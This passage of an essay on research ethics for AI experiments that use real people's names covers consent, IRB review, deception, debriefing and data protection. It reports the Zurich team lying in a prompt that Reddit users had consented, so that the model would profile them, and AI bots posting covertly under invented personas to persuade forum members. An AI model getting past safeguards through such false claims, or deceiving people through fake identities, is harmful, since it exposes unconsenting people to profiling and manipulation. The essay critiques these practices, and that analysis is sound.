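In AI research, the closest equivalent of the father is someone who appears in a volunteer's inbox, rather than a celebrity named in a prompt. If 20 volunteers let researchers connect an agent to their e-mail, the agent may read private messages from thousands of friends, relatives and colleagues. These people have not agreed to take part, but they could still be human subjects because the study uses identifiable private information about them. If a board decides that they are not, the federal rules do not protect them. The study may then neither require nor consider consent and confidentiality for them, as *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research* notes about family members.

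### E-mails that worried website operators

A later study caused trouble even though its researchers had consulted an IRB. In 2021, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, of Princeton and Radboud universities, studied how websites handle people's requests to see their personal data under European and Californian privacy law. Their automated system searched popular websites for suitable e-mail addresses. If an address was fairly likely to be suitable, the system sent it a message describing the study. If the likelihood was even higher, the system could send several messages imitating enquiries from ordinary users.

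A template reproduced by the law firm Goodwin (2022) begins with the supposed user's name and place of residence. It then asks whether the company would process a request from someone outside the European Union or California, and how to submit one. The questions are harmless, but some messages ended by asking for a reply within 45 days and citing the California Civil Code. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that they did not mention Princeton or any research project, and that some recipients feared legal action.

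Some of those recipients were volunteers who ran small social media sites. A critic writes in *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* that they could either pay for a lawyer or ignore the message and risk a more expensive lawsuit.

Princeton's IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research because, as Teixeira and colleagues explain, it focused on websites' policies and the e-mails did not ask for personally identifiable information. This is a defensible reading of "about whom", but the people who answered the e-mails bore the burden of the study, and the board's decision did nothing to reduce it.

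The researchers stopped sending messages on 15 December 2021. Mayer, who led the study, apologised and accepted responsibility. The team then told recipients to disregard the earlier e-mails, and deleted all the responses by the end of the year. An experimenter who lets an AI agent write to real organisations could easily repeat the mistake, because the messages may seem to test only the agent.

### Should ethics review cover bystanders?

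One proposed remedy is for boards to consider research bystanders as well as participants. Medical researchers have some experience with this. Hammerschmidt describes a study that tested whether bone marrow patients did better with blood from donors who had never had cytomegalovirus, a common infection. The study would have used almost all the virus-free blood in a community, leaving other transfusion patients at greater risk. The researchers solved the problem by choosing communities where the virus was rare. In another study, researchers who brought cocaine users into a medical research centre paid for extra guards.

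Mollen describes a broader proposal by Resseguier and Ufert that ethics frameworks for AI research should cover harm to communities, society and the environment, and that assessment should continue after the system is in use.

The main objection is that review could grow without limit. Hammerschmidt points out that a genetic study of one child also reveals which relatives carry a disease. If those relatives all count as research subjects, researchers need consent from the whole family. Lenn Murrelle, who co-directed VCU's twin registry, reported fears in VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001) that new consent requirements could "overburden and stifle important research". Some researchers had already stopped collecting information about third parties because the rules were unclear.

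The Common Rule's criteria for approving a study are narrow. They concern risks to subjects, and boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. Boards must also have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", so the rule does cover risks to other people, but mostly after a problem has occurred.

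Murrelle's objection is convincing if protecting bystanders means getting everyone's consent, because an audit of 984 politicians would then probably never start. The objection is much weaker if researchers only have to write a short assessment of who could receive a message, who could lose privacy or reputation, and how the researchers will prevent these harms. The blood study protected bystanders through its choice of location, and an AI experiment can often protect them by disabling an agent's e-mail.

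Marianne Elliott, a former federal research-protection official, suggested that boards consider whether a reasonable person would want to be asked before researchers collected information about them. This is a sensible test for experiments involving named people too. It will not always give the same answer, but the present system is also inconsistent. Cynthia Dunn, a consultant who had worked at a large commercial IRB, said the same board could decide the same issue differently on different days.

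### What researchers report, and one study that asked afterwards

AI researchers have often said little about ethics review, even when people clearly took part in their studies. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to examine papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected data from human participants. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. The share reporting review was 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI.

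Some teams may have obtained approval without mentioning it. The figures are several years old and don't cover experiments like Transluce's, which have no participants. Even paid raters can fall outside a checklist's definition of a human subject. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, lists annotators separately from human subjects. The NeurIPS requirement to follow an institution's review process, described earlier, doesn't much help a researcher without an institution.

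*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026), a study by an independent researcher, used three handwritten answers to a community-college biology exam's extra-credit question about happiness. The students were 17, 28 and 45. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender.

Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, but three other models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's rather formal answer to an adult in 90% of trials. When the models had to estimate the student's age without a list of options, even the best was right only a third of the time.

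The students wrote and signed their answers for a class, before Lee had the idea for the study. Lee reports that the signed originals were later lost, and that no record of research consent or formal ethics review exists. The paper prints the three answers in full, without names but with each writer's age and gender. Lee is now asking the writers for written consent. If a writer refuses, Lee will remove that writer's text from the released data and from later versions of the paper.

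As an independent researcher, Lee may not have had to follow the Common Rule. If the rule did apply, the students would probably count as human subjects. They gave their answers to a teacher for course credit and had little reason to expect publication. Lee has removed their names, but must still be able to identify them to ask for consent. A review board could have raised all this before the answers were given to the models.

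Lee deserves credit for disclosing the problem so plainly, but asking for consent after publication gives the students much less control than asking beforehand. The licence lets anyone copy the released texts, so if a student now refuses, Lee can delete the answer from the project's own files but cannot recall copies others have already made.

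## Asking for consent, or justifying its absence

Lee's students had agreed only to hand in an answer to a teacher. Trott explains that consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and decide without undue pressure. Someone who agrees only to "help with a study of AI" understands very little of what they are agreeing to, because such a study can use them in several quite different ways.

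### Five separate permissions

The most limited permission a person can give is for researchers to use their name in prompts. The company that runs the model will receive the name, but this takes little privacy from a well-known person.

Permission to use unpublished material, such as e-mails or a diary, goes much further. It lets the researchers and the company read things that hardly anyone else has seen, including things about the writer's friends. Someone who doesn't mind appearing in a prompt may well refuse to share such material.

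Publishing results requires separate permission because more people will see them. A volunteer may want to know whether a model treats her as less trustworthy than other users, but not want her employer to read about it. She also can't judge whether a result should be published before she has seen it. Researchers could ask her at the start whether they may include her in group averages, and ask about publishing any individual result once they can show it to her.

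A volunteer's consent to the publication of a score does not cover the transcripts behind it. The score is a single number, but the transcripts may include hundreds of statements about the volunteer, some of them false.

Later reuse of personal data is the hardest use to agree to, because nobody knows what future studies will involve. The Common Rule allows "broad consent" to future research with identifiable private information, but researchers have to describe the types of research that might follow. A person who let one team use her e-mails to study a chatbot's tone could reasonably object if another team used them to train a model that imitates her.

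A consent form can give each permission its own checkbox. It should state the date after which the researchers can no longer remove a participant's data.

### Testing a model on one's own name

Some studies make consent part of the design by having people check what a model produces about themselves. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early tool for this, which lets people write prompts from their own personal details and see how much a model reveals. The researchers demonstrated it on OPT-1.3B, a small model trained on a public dataset.

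In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) applied the idea to commercial models and recruited 303 adults living in 19 EU countries. Participants read a privacy policy, agreed not to look up anyone else, and typed in their full names. They chose three of 50 features, such as eye colour or place of residence, and entered the true answers.

The tool measured how strongly GPT-4o linked each answer to the name. If Harry Potter entered "Hogwarts" as his residence, the tool would keep only "Ho", mix it with 20 random pairs of letters, and have the model complete sentences such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". It used up to five wordings of each sentence, so one feature could take as many as 105 requests. The tool scored the link as stronger if the model produced "Hogwarts" more often and with higher probability. It also corrected for the answers the model would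 give about an unnamed person.

The model's top guess was right 45% of the time. Accuracy reached at least 60% for 11 features, including gender (94%) and sexual orientation (about 83%). Some of these 11 results are less impressive than they sound, because only three people checked which awards they had received, and eight checked how many people they had killed, where a guess of zero is likely to be right.

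Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that they did not store the names and that the full answers stayed in the participants' browsers. But OpenAI necessarily received each name and the two-letter fragments, and participants explicitly agreed to that.

Even this careful design included people who had not consented. Ten participants tested the model on their mother's name and six on a child's. For comparison, the researchers also tested it on 100 famous people, whom they chose for their extensive Wikipedia coverage and did not recruit.

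Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation. Yet 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them, so people may want some control even over outputs they don't mind.

Letting participants choose which features to test was right, but it also left little evidence about some of the most sensitive ones. In a survey of 155 people, Staufer and Morehouse had found that phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions worried respondents most. When participants used the tool, fewer than 3% chose to test their phone number, and the same was true of medical conditions.

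### Simulating volunteers

Volunteers give up much more when researchers simulate them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for interviews averaging about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer asked participants for their life stories and whether they or people close to them had ever been arrested. Participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money, and took the same tests again two weeks later.

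The researchers simulated each person by putting that person's information in a prompt and telling a model to answer as the person would. They compared the model's answers with real answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. The simulations matched 60.4% of people's answers when the prompt contained only demographic facts, and 72.8% when it contained the interview and other survey answers. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

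An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) repeats. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. The same calculation with the newer figures, 72.8 ÷ 79.5, gives about 92%.

The newer results also suggest that researchers could ask less of volunteers. Survey answers alone gave an accuracy of 69.3%, and adding a two-hour life story raised it by only 3.5 percentage points. A researcher simulating political attitudes could often leave out the life story, which is the most revealing material.

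The study also shows why reuse needs its own permission. Park and colleagues now run their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist when the volunteers gave their interviews. They also trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the volunteers' data. If a volunteer withdraws, researchers can delete the transcript, but they still face the problem of making a trained model unlearn it.

Stanford HAI warns of harm to privacy and reputation, and calls for consent and monitoring mechanisms. Reputations are at risk because even the simulations with 72.8% accuracy get more than a quarter of the answers wrong, and a reader who sees a wrong answer next to a volunteer's name may take it for the volunteer's own view.

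Later projects have collected data from more people. *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset cited in *Mind the Gaps* (2026), contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. But more data has not solved the accuracy problem. A new study found that "digital twins" do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent (reported in Gupta, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, 2026).

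### Thirteen authors, four years later

People can agree to take part in a study and still suffer for it years later. In spring 2022, Google began recruiting professional writers to try Wordcraft, a text editor built on its language model LaMDA. According to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study*, 13 writers signed strict nondisclosure agreements and had eight weeks to write a short story, using the model as much or as little as they liked. At least one used no AI-generated text. Google published the stories online with a paper about the project.

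On 6 August 2026, the author Lily Lachance posted a link to the project on Bluesky and accused the writers of helping to legitimise a "plagiarism machine". Other users threatened to boycott the writers' books and circulated lists of their names.

The 13 participants seem to have received too little information in 2022. One of them, Eugenia Triantafyllou, said she did not know that Google had trained the model on copyrighted material. Another said that Google never explained how the technology worked. Google's own paper records that several participants were seriously concerned about not knowing where the model's suggestions came from. Google could have addressed those concerns at the time, even though it could not have predicted in a consent form how far opinion among writers would turn against AI.

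The writers had also published stories under their own names, so anyone could list them. Volunteers in an experiment on names can be less exposed, because researchers can use their real names in the prompts and code numbers in the paper. This limits the damage to volunteers if taking part later becomes unpopular, but only if the researchers also keep the transcripts private or remove the names from them.

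### When an IRB can waive consent

The Common Rule lets an IRB waive consent if a study meets five conditions. These formally apply only if the named people are human subjects, but they are useful for judging other studies too. The table applies them to a study like Transluce's, with a list of 70 well-known people in AI.

| Condition for a waiver | Does the list of 70 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The study poses minimal risk, no greater than people meet in daily life or routine tests | Probably, if the paper reports only group averages; doubtful if it ranks people by name |
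| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Probably not |
| They could not practicably use information that doesn't identify anyone | Yes, if the claim is about models recognising people |
| The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare | Depends on what the researchers publish |
| People get further information afterwards, where appropriate | Yes, if the researchers write to them |

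The practicability condition is the main obstacle, because asking 70 people for consent is inconvenient but hardly impracticable. Most of their addresses are public, and a much shorter list would have been enough for the main result.

Researchers often argue that asking for consent would spoil the experiment. In the Reddit study, the researchers said that revealing the use of AI would have made the experiment unfeasible. Trott replies that an experiment is not worth running without consent just because getting consent would make it hard to run.

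Asking for consent could have affected the results of the Reddit experiment, because people who know that a machine is arguing with them may react differently. Researchers who study a model's response to the name "Amanda Askell" do not have this problem, since the response does not change when Askell reads an e-mail about the study. Asking could affect their results only if the named person can change the model. For example, a chief executive who learns that researchers will test whether the company's chatbot favours him could order a fix before they start.

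### The public-figure argument

A researcher who doesn't ask for consent can argue that public figures have to put up with scrutiny. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The person has chosen a public role.
2. People in public roles must accept scrutiny of how they perform them, even if nobody asks them first.
3. The experiment uses only public information relevant to the role.
4. The experiment is a form of that scrutiny.
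5. It adds little to the harm that the person already risks from public comment.

The argument works well when a model describes or rates a head of state. The famous people in Staufer and Morehouse's study included Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the president of Germany. They report that the model Grok-3 gave his place of work as Schloss Bellevue, a palace in Berlin, and they hardly needed his permission for that. But the study's 50 features also included sexual orientation and medical conditions. Premise 3 fails for those even for a president, except perhaps for an illness that affects how he does the job.

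Researchers can justify not asking the head of an AI company for consent when a test concerns the company or that person's public decisions. The public has a good reason to know whether a company's model favours its own boss, and requiring consent would let the boss block the test. This reasoning does not cover tests involving the boss's family or home address.

The argument is weaker for a mid-career researcher who is well known in one field and unknown outside it. The first two premises hold within that field, because anyone may criticise her papers, but premise 5 does not. One more ranking makes little difference to a president, but a report that an AI model distrusts this researcher could be among the first things a future employer finds, and she has no press office to explain that the score describes the model. Premise 4 is also weak, because the experiment doesn't examine her work.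 The experimenters should get her consent before they publish a result that names her.

A private critic, such as someone whose single post attacking an AI company spread widely, has not taken on a public role. It would be useful to know whether models treat critics worse, but researchers can study this with volunteers or, if the claim doesn't depend on the model recognizing the person, with invented critics. Singling out a real critic without asking might also discourage others from speaking up.

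Premise 4 has a further problem when the named person is only the supposed user. An experimenter who tells a model that its user is the president is scrutinising the model, not the president, so the reason for skipping consent must be the public's interest in how models treat powerful people. That is a good reason to use the names of presidents and laboratory chiefs, but it hardly applies to the mid-career researcher.

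### Vetoes and biased samples

Requiring consent in every case would let powerful people block research into how AI treats them. A laboratory chief could withhold consent to avoid embarrassment as easily as a private critic could to avoid harassment, and the chief is more likely to have lawyers who advise doing so. This is a good reason not to require consent from everyone, but it doesn't justify failing to ask the private critic.

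Asking for consent can also bias the sample. In most research on people, volunteers may behave differently from those who refuse. These experiments measure the model's behaviour, so refusals matter only if the model would have treated the people who refused differently. It might, because people who have been involved in a scandal have good reason to refuse, and the model's training data may cover the scandal more than anything else about them. Researchers could check for this bias by comparing the public profiles of those who agreed and those who refused, without entering the refusers' names into a model.

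People do not consent to experiments by being famous. An actor who gives interviews has agreed to answer questions about films, not to be used in tests of chatbots. So even when researchers have a good reason not to ask for permission, they still have some reason to tell the people involved what they are doing.

### Notice with a right to object

One compromise is to tell people about the study in advance and leave out those who object. Data protection law may require some notice, but this approach has only been proposed as a general practice for experiments that use real people's names.

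The notice should explain who is running the study, what the prompts will say about the person, which companies will receive those prompts, and what the researchers plan to publish. It should give the person time to reply, perhaps three weeks. An objection from the private critic or the mid-career researcher should stop any test that names them. A head of state's objection need not stop a test that concerns the office, but the researchers should answer it and report that they went ahead.

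Notifying people and letting them object keeps more of the sample than requiring consent does. Suppose researchers contact 70 people, of whom 25 agree, three object and 42 don't reply. A study that requires consent can use 25 names, while one that excludes only those who object can use 67. But the 42 who didn't reply have not consented, and some may never have seen the message. The paper should state how many people the researchers tried to notify and how many objected, and should not describe everyone else as having agreed.

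The time needed to notify people depends mostly on how many are named. As a rough estimate, if it takes 15 minutes to find and check an address and send a notice, and one person in ten sends a reply that takes 20 minutes to handle, notifying 70 people would take about 20 hours. That is little compared with the other work in such a study. Notifying 5,000 would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks.

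Software could find the addresses and send the messages much faster, but it would make mistakes, and a badly worded mass mailing can cause a lot of worry, as the Princeton e-mails did. Many people would also be unreachable. If the researchers found addresses for 59 people in every 70, as Zhong and colleagues did, they would still miss nearly 800 of the 5,000, and AI researchers are probably easier to reach than most people.

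If a study uses 5,000 names, researchers would do better to publish a searchable list of them with a simple way to object, and to write individually only to people whose own results might appear in the paper. But most people on the list will never see it, and anyone else can use it to find out whom the researchers are testing. A public list therefore suits members of parliament much better than private critics. For private critics, researchers should ask permission or use fewer names.

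If advance notice would let a company change its model, researchers could collect the responses first, then notify the people named and delete the data of anyone who objects. But by then the company running the model will already have received the names. Delaying notice therefore makes sense for the head of an AI laboratory but is hard to justify for anyone with less power over the model.

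## Deception, impersonation and debriefing

Researchers can delay telling people about a study without telling them anything false. Deception goes further, and psychologists have detailed rules for it. These rules protect participants, so before applying them to a prompt that names the wrong user, a researcher has to work out who, if anyone, ends up believing something false.

### When the rules allow deception

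The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study is likely to be valuable enough to justify it and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when a participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants can then withdraw their data.

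The code's separate standard for debriefing requires researchers to promptly offer participants information about the study and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of. Admitting to a deception is therefore not enough if researchers know that a participant still believes something false because of it. If researchers have good reason to delay debriefing, they must reduce the risk of harm in the meantime.

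This code is for psychologists, and the APA was still revising it in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*. A computer scientist at a US university is more likely to have to follow the Common Rule, which allows deception in two ways. One is an exemption for harmless interventions whose participants agree beforehand that they may be misled. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explains in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that review adds little when the risk is low and people's advance agreement respects their autonomy.

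The other way is for an IRB to approve a consent form that omits or changes some of the usual information. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, lists the same five conditions for this as for waiving consent altogether. Universities may ask for more. For example, BYU IRB's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for showing that alternatives are inadequate and for responding to participants who become distressed.

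### Who believes the false name?

Zhong and colleagues falsely told Claude that its user was Amanda Askell. Neither psychology's ethics code nor the Common Rule counts a model as a participant or addresses whether lying to a model can wrong it, but such a lie can still put people at risk.

In the Reddit experiment, a team at the University of Zurich wanted a model to infer forum members' characteristics from their old posts. The team's prompt said that these users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of them had. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, objects that the researchers lied to get around the model's ethical guidelines. A model's reluctance to profile strangers protects them, so the lie put the forum members at risk without their knowledge. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, were studying Askell's name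 itself. Reviewers should check whether any false statement in a prompt is meant to make the model drop a protection that other people rely on.

The company that runs the model also receives the false name. Its staff are unlikely to be fooled by requests from the researchers' own account, but its records may appear to show a real person making a request they never made. If someone at the company, or a hacker, found Zhong and colleagues' request for help with a hoax next to a real researcher's e-mail address, they might not realise it came from an experiment.

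Whether a false name breaks the company's terms depends on their wording. Because terms can change, researchers should save a copy of those in force when the study starts and check whether they prohibit all impersonation or only impersonation that misleads people. Reddit has the narrower rule, which forbids impersonating an individual or entity in a misleading manner, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A similar rule at an AI company would probably not cover a name in a prompt that no other person reads, but it would cover a bot that posts under that name. If the terms are unclear, researchers can ask the company, which also lets it know that the requests are a test. They should not open an account in the named person's name, because that would deceive the company.

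Researchers can deceive human raters without meaning to. A rater who sees a request for a hoax under Askell's name may reasonably conclude that she sent it. Usually the simplest solution is to remove the names, which also keeps raters' opinions of the person from affecting their ratings. Trott distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, such as not telling people during a Turing test whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Withholding a name is also incomplete disclosure. If raters need the name, a notice on the same page should state that the named person did not write the prompt.

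The experiment attributed words to Askell but did not lead her to believe anything false, so there was nothing for a debriefing to correct. The attribution matters little while only a model reads the words, but Zhong and colleagues posted their transcripts online, where anyone can read them. Researchers who do this should put an explanatory notice in every file, since a transcript can easily become separated from its paper.

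### Inventing misconduct

Putting a false name on a prompt implies only that the named person typed it, whereas inventing a scandal accuses them of doing something wrong. Elbouanani and colleagues put politicians' names into sentences about matters such as undisclosed business ties. They showed these sentences to models, but vignette studies in political science sometimes show people an invented statement or scandal involving a real politician and then ask what they think of the politician.

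Correcting a false accusation against a politician may not undo its effect. People can accept that the accusation was false and still think less of the politician, which political psychologists call a "belief echo". A debriefing that only checks whether participants now know the truth would miss this.

Recent research on conspiracy theories gives a better idea of what a thorough debriefing can achieve. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, the model was a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and its instructions allowed it to invent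 evidence.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Those who had heard the case for the conspiracy then had a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions and had to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated their belief again so the researchers could check whether the correction had worked.

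In the first experiment, the case for the conspiracy raised belief by an average of 13.6 points. The debriefing lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the model, and finished at 10%.

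This is a strong result, but Costello and colleagues took the last measurement immediately after the debriefing, so it doesn't show whether the correction lasted. The second model also only had to rebut false claims, and true claims can mislead too. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracies by about 4.6 points. In an exploratory analysis, arguing for one conspiracy theory also increased belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned.

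The overshoot is welcome when the belief is a false conspiracy theory, but it would be a problem in a study of a real politician. If participants left with a better opinion of a senator than they came with, the experiment would still have changed their views. A debriefing about a real person should aim to return opinions to where they were, so researchers need to measure both belief in the accusation and opinions of the person, before the experiment and after the debriefing.

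### Protecting raters and cleaning up logs

Most AI experiments can avoid this difficulty, because raters rarely need to know whom an invented accusation is about. If they are judging whether a model called something a conflict of interest or a minor lapse, researchers can replace the name with "the politician". When the name is essential, researchers can often use a documented event instead of an invented one. Finke and Casper, for example, tested models on real news stories about AI companies.

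When a study really does need raters to read a false accusation against a real person, the conspiracy experiments provide a good model to adapt:

1. Before raters agree to take part, tell them that they will read false claims about real people.
2. Label each false claim on the page where it appears, unless the label would defeat the purpose of the study. Some raters will quit before they reach the debriefing.
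3. At the end, say exactly which claims were false, correct any misleading impression left by true ones, and ask raters to confirm that they understand.
4. Check what they believe, and contact at least some of them again a few weeks later.

The last step goes beyond what Costello and colleagues did. Researchers should also prevent the claims from spreading. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory, which nobody published.

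Researchers also have to consider that the AI company may keep their prompts. A sentence saying that a named senator hid business ties looks the same in a log whether it came from an experiment or a real accuser. Elbouanani and colleagues' design offers a partial solution, because their sentences had a blank for the name and the models they tested can run on researchers' own computers. A team that fills in the names only on its own computers doesn't need to send any false accusations to an outside company.

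This won't work if the model is available only through a company's servers. The researchers could then use milder accusations, name fewer people, and ask the company to delete the prompts quickly. They should also keep their own record of which claims they invented, and remove the names from any transcripts they release, since publishing a false accusation could be defamatory.

### The Zurich experiment

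The University of Zurich's experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview combined several kinds of deception. On the forum, which has 3.8 million users, people post an opinion they accept may be wrong and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used language models to write replies and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

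Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had been "shadow-banned", meaning other users could no longer see their posts. The remaining 13 stayed active, and the bots posted about 1,700 comments in total.

The prompt told the model not to lie about "facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. Trott points out that these instructions contradict each other. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate model read people's posting histories and guessed their age, race, gender, location and political beliefs to personalise some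 of the arguments. The researchers say they reviewed every comment by hand, but their plan allowed them to do so shortly after posting, when someone might already have read the comment.

According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the researchers found that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's minds, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Munger notes that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people were more likely to keep their posts up after a persuasive reply, this would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. He adds that few human members have time to write as much as a model can.

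The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four related studies, of which only this one involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed it. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the team never sought approval for the change to personalised arguments.

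After collecting their data, the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators informed the members on 26 April 2025 and listed the accounts used in it. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, the university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator but considered it disproportionate to suppress the results, because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

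Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It said the ethics committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

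### The researchers' defence, and the replies

The researchers' best argument was that a study asking for consent cannot measure what could be achieved by real manipulators, who will not ask for it. They said earlier studies of AI persuasion took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants.

Studies with consent can still be informative despite this limitation. Costello and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their beliefs considerably. To learn what a false human identity adds, researchers could have recruited forum users who agreed that, for a month, some of the people replying to them might be machines. Those users would probably have been more suspicious than usual, so the study might have underestimated the effect. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting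 on anyone who had not consented.

The researchers also argued that their impact was negligible because they posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000. That is about 0.2% of the total, but the share is a poor measure of harm to the people who received the comments. Someone who confides in a fellow survivor of sexual violence, and later learns that it was a chatbot, gets little comfort from knowing that most other comments were genuine. Trott adds that if AI persuasion is dangerous enough to justify the study, it is hard to see why it would be harmless when researchers do it.

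The experiment also harmed the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenges AI poses.

The researchers' last defence was that the ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach. Review provides some protection against a team's own bias, but the defence is weak because this team did not follow the committee's advice. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that a committee should have checked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether no other method could answer the question, whether the knowledge was worth it, and whether participants would be debriefed and given the chance to withdraw their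 data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school's administration before working there.

Hurst thinks the study would probably not have counted as low-risk once it involved posing as a trauma therapist, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen that persona. Committees reviewing AI experiments should ask for sample outputs as well as the prompts, because a permission as vague as "make up a persona" leaves the most sensitive choices to the model.

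The Zurich debriefing also fell short of psychology's standard. Telling the moderators was a start, but the people who had read the invented life stories needed to be told too. Someone who changed their mind about sexual violence because of a survivor's story needs to know that this particular story was false. Readers could find this out from the moderators' list of user accounts, but only if they saw the list and remembered whom they had talked to.

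### Does power weaken the claim not to be deceived?

Public officials are in a different position from Reddit users, who have no duty to let anyone test them. Political scientists have often deceived officials. In a typical audit, researchers write to legislators as invented constituents, vary the name or another detail, and compare the replies. If researchers disclosed that they were testing for bias against Black constituents, they would learn very little about how legislators normally behave.

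Officials have a weaker claim to be left alone here because answering constituents is part of their job, and the public has a strong interest in whether they do it fairly. But fictitious requests still take staff time away from real constituents, and offices that discover the deception may begin to doubt genuine letters. The website operators who received Princeton's imitation enquiries had a similar experience.

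Under the American Political Science Association's 2020 principles for research on human subjects, researchers should consider how differences in power between themselves and the people they study affect consent and the balance of risks and benefits. They should generally seek consent from people who are directly involved, especially if they might well refuse, and think carefully about how deception conflicts with those people's autonomy. Researchers who have good reason to depart from these principles should say so and justify it when they publish. A team that deceives a senator can therefore cite the senator's power as one reason, but still has to show that the deception was necessary.

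Most experiments that put an official's name in a prompt don't need the argument from power, because they never send the official a false message. That argument also doesn't justify inventing a scandal, because a fake bribery story, unlike a fake letter from a constituent, doesn't test how a governor does the job. If the story reaches raters, the experiment deceives them rather than the governor, and they are ordinary voters with no special power.

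## Data protection duties when a study uses names

An experiment can create legal duties towards the people it names even if it deceives nobody. In Europe, most of these duties come from the GDPR, and they begin when a researcher enters the first name in a spreadsheet, before any model processes it.

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) gives an unusually frank account of trying to meet data protection duties. The study tested how often AI models recommend a particular person when a buyer asks for an estate agent, a car salesperson or an insurance broker. On 24 July 2026, Żatuchin put 120 questions to four models with web search, five times each, for a total of 2,400 calls. The questions concerned cities in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. The models named an individual professional in 25.8% of their answers.

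Żatuchin compiled a list of 939 real professionals from LinkedIn searches to check how many of their names would appear in AI models' output. Only 26 did. All 939 were data subjects, even though none of them took part in the study.

### Lists, prompts and answers

Each entry on the list had a name, a job headline, a city or region and a link to a LinkedIn profile. All of this was public, but the GDPR covers public personal data too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, takes this view of data collected from websites in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft concerns private organisations that collect training data, so it applies to experiments only by analogy.

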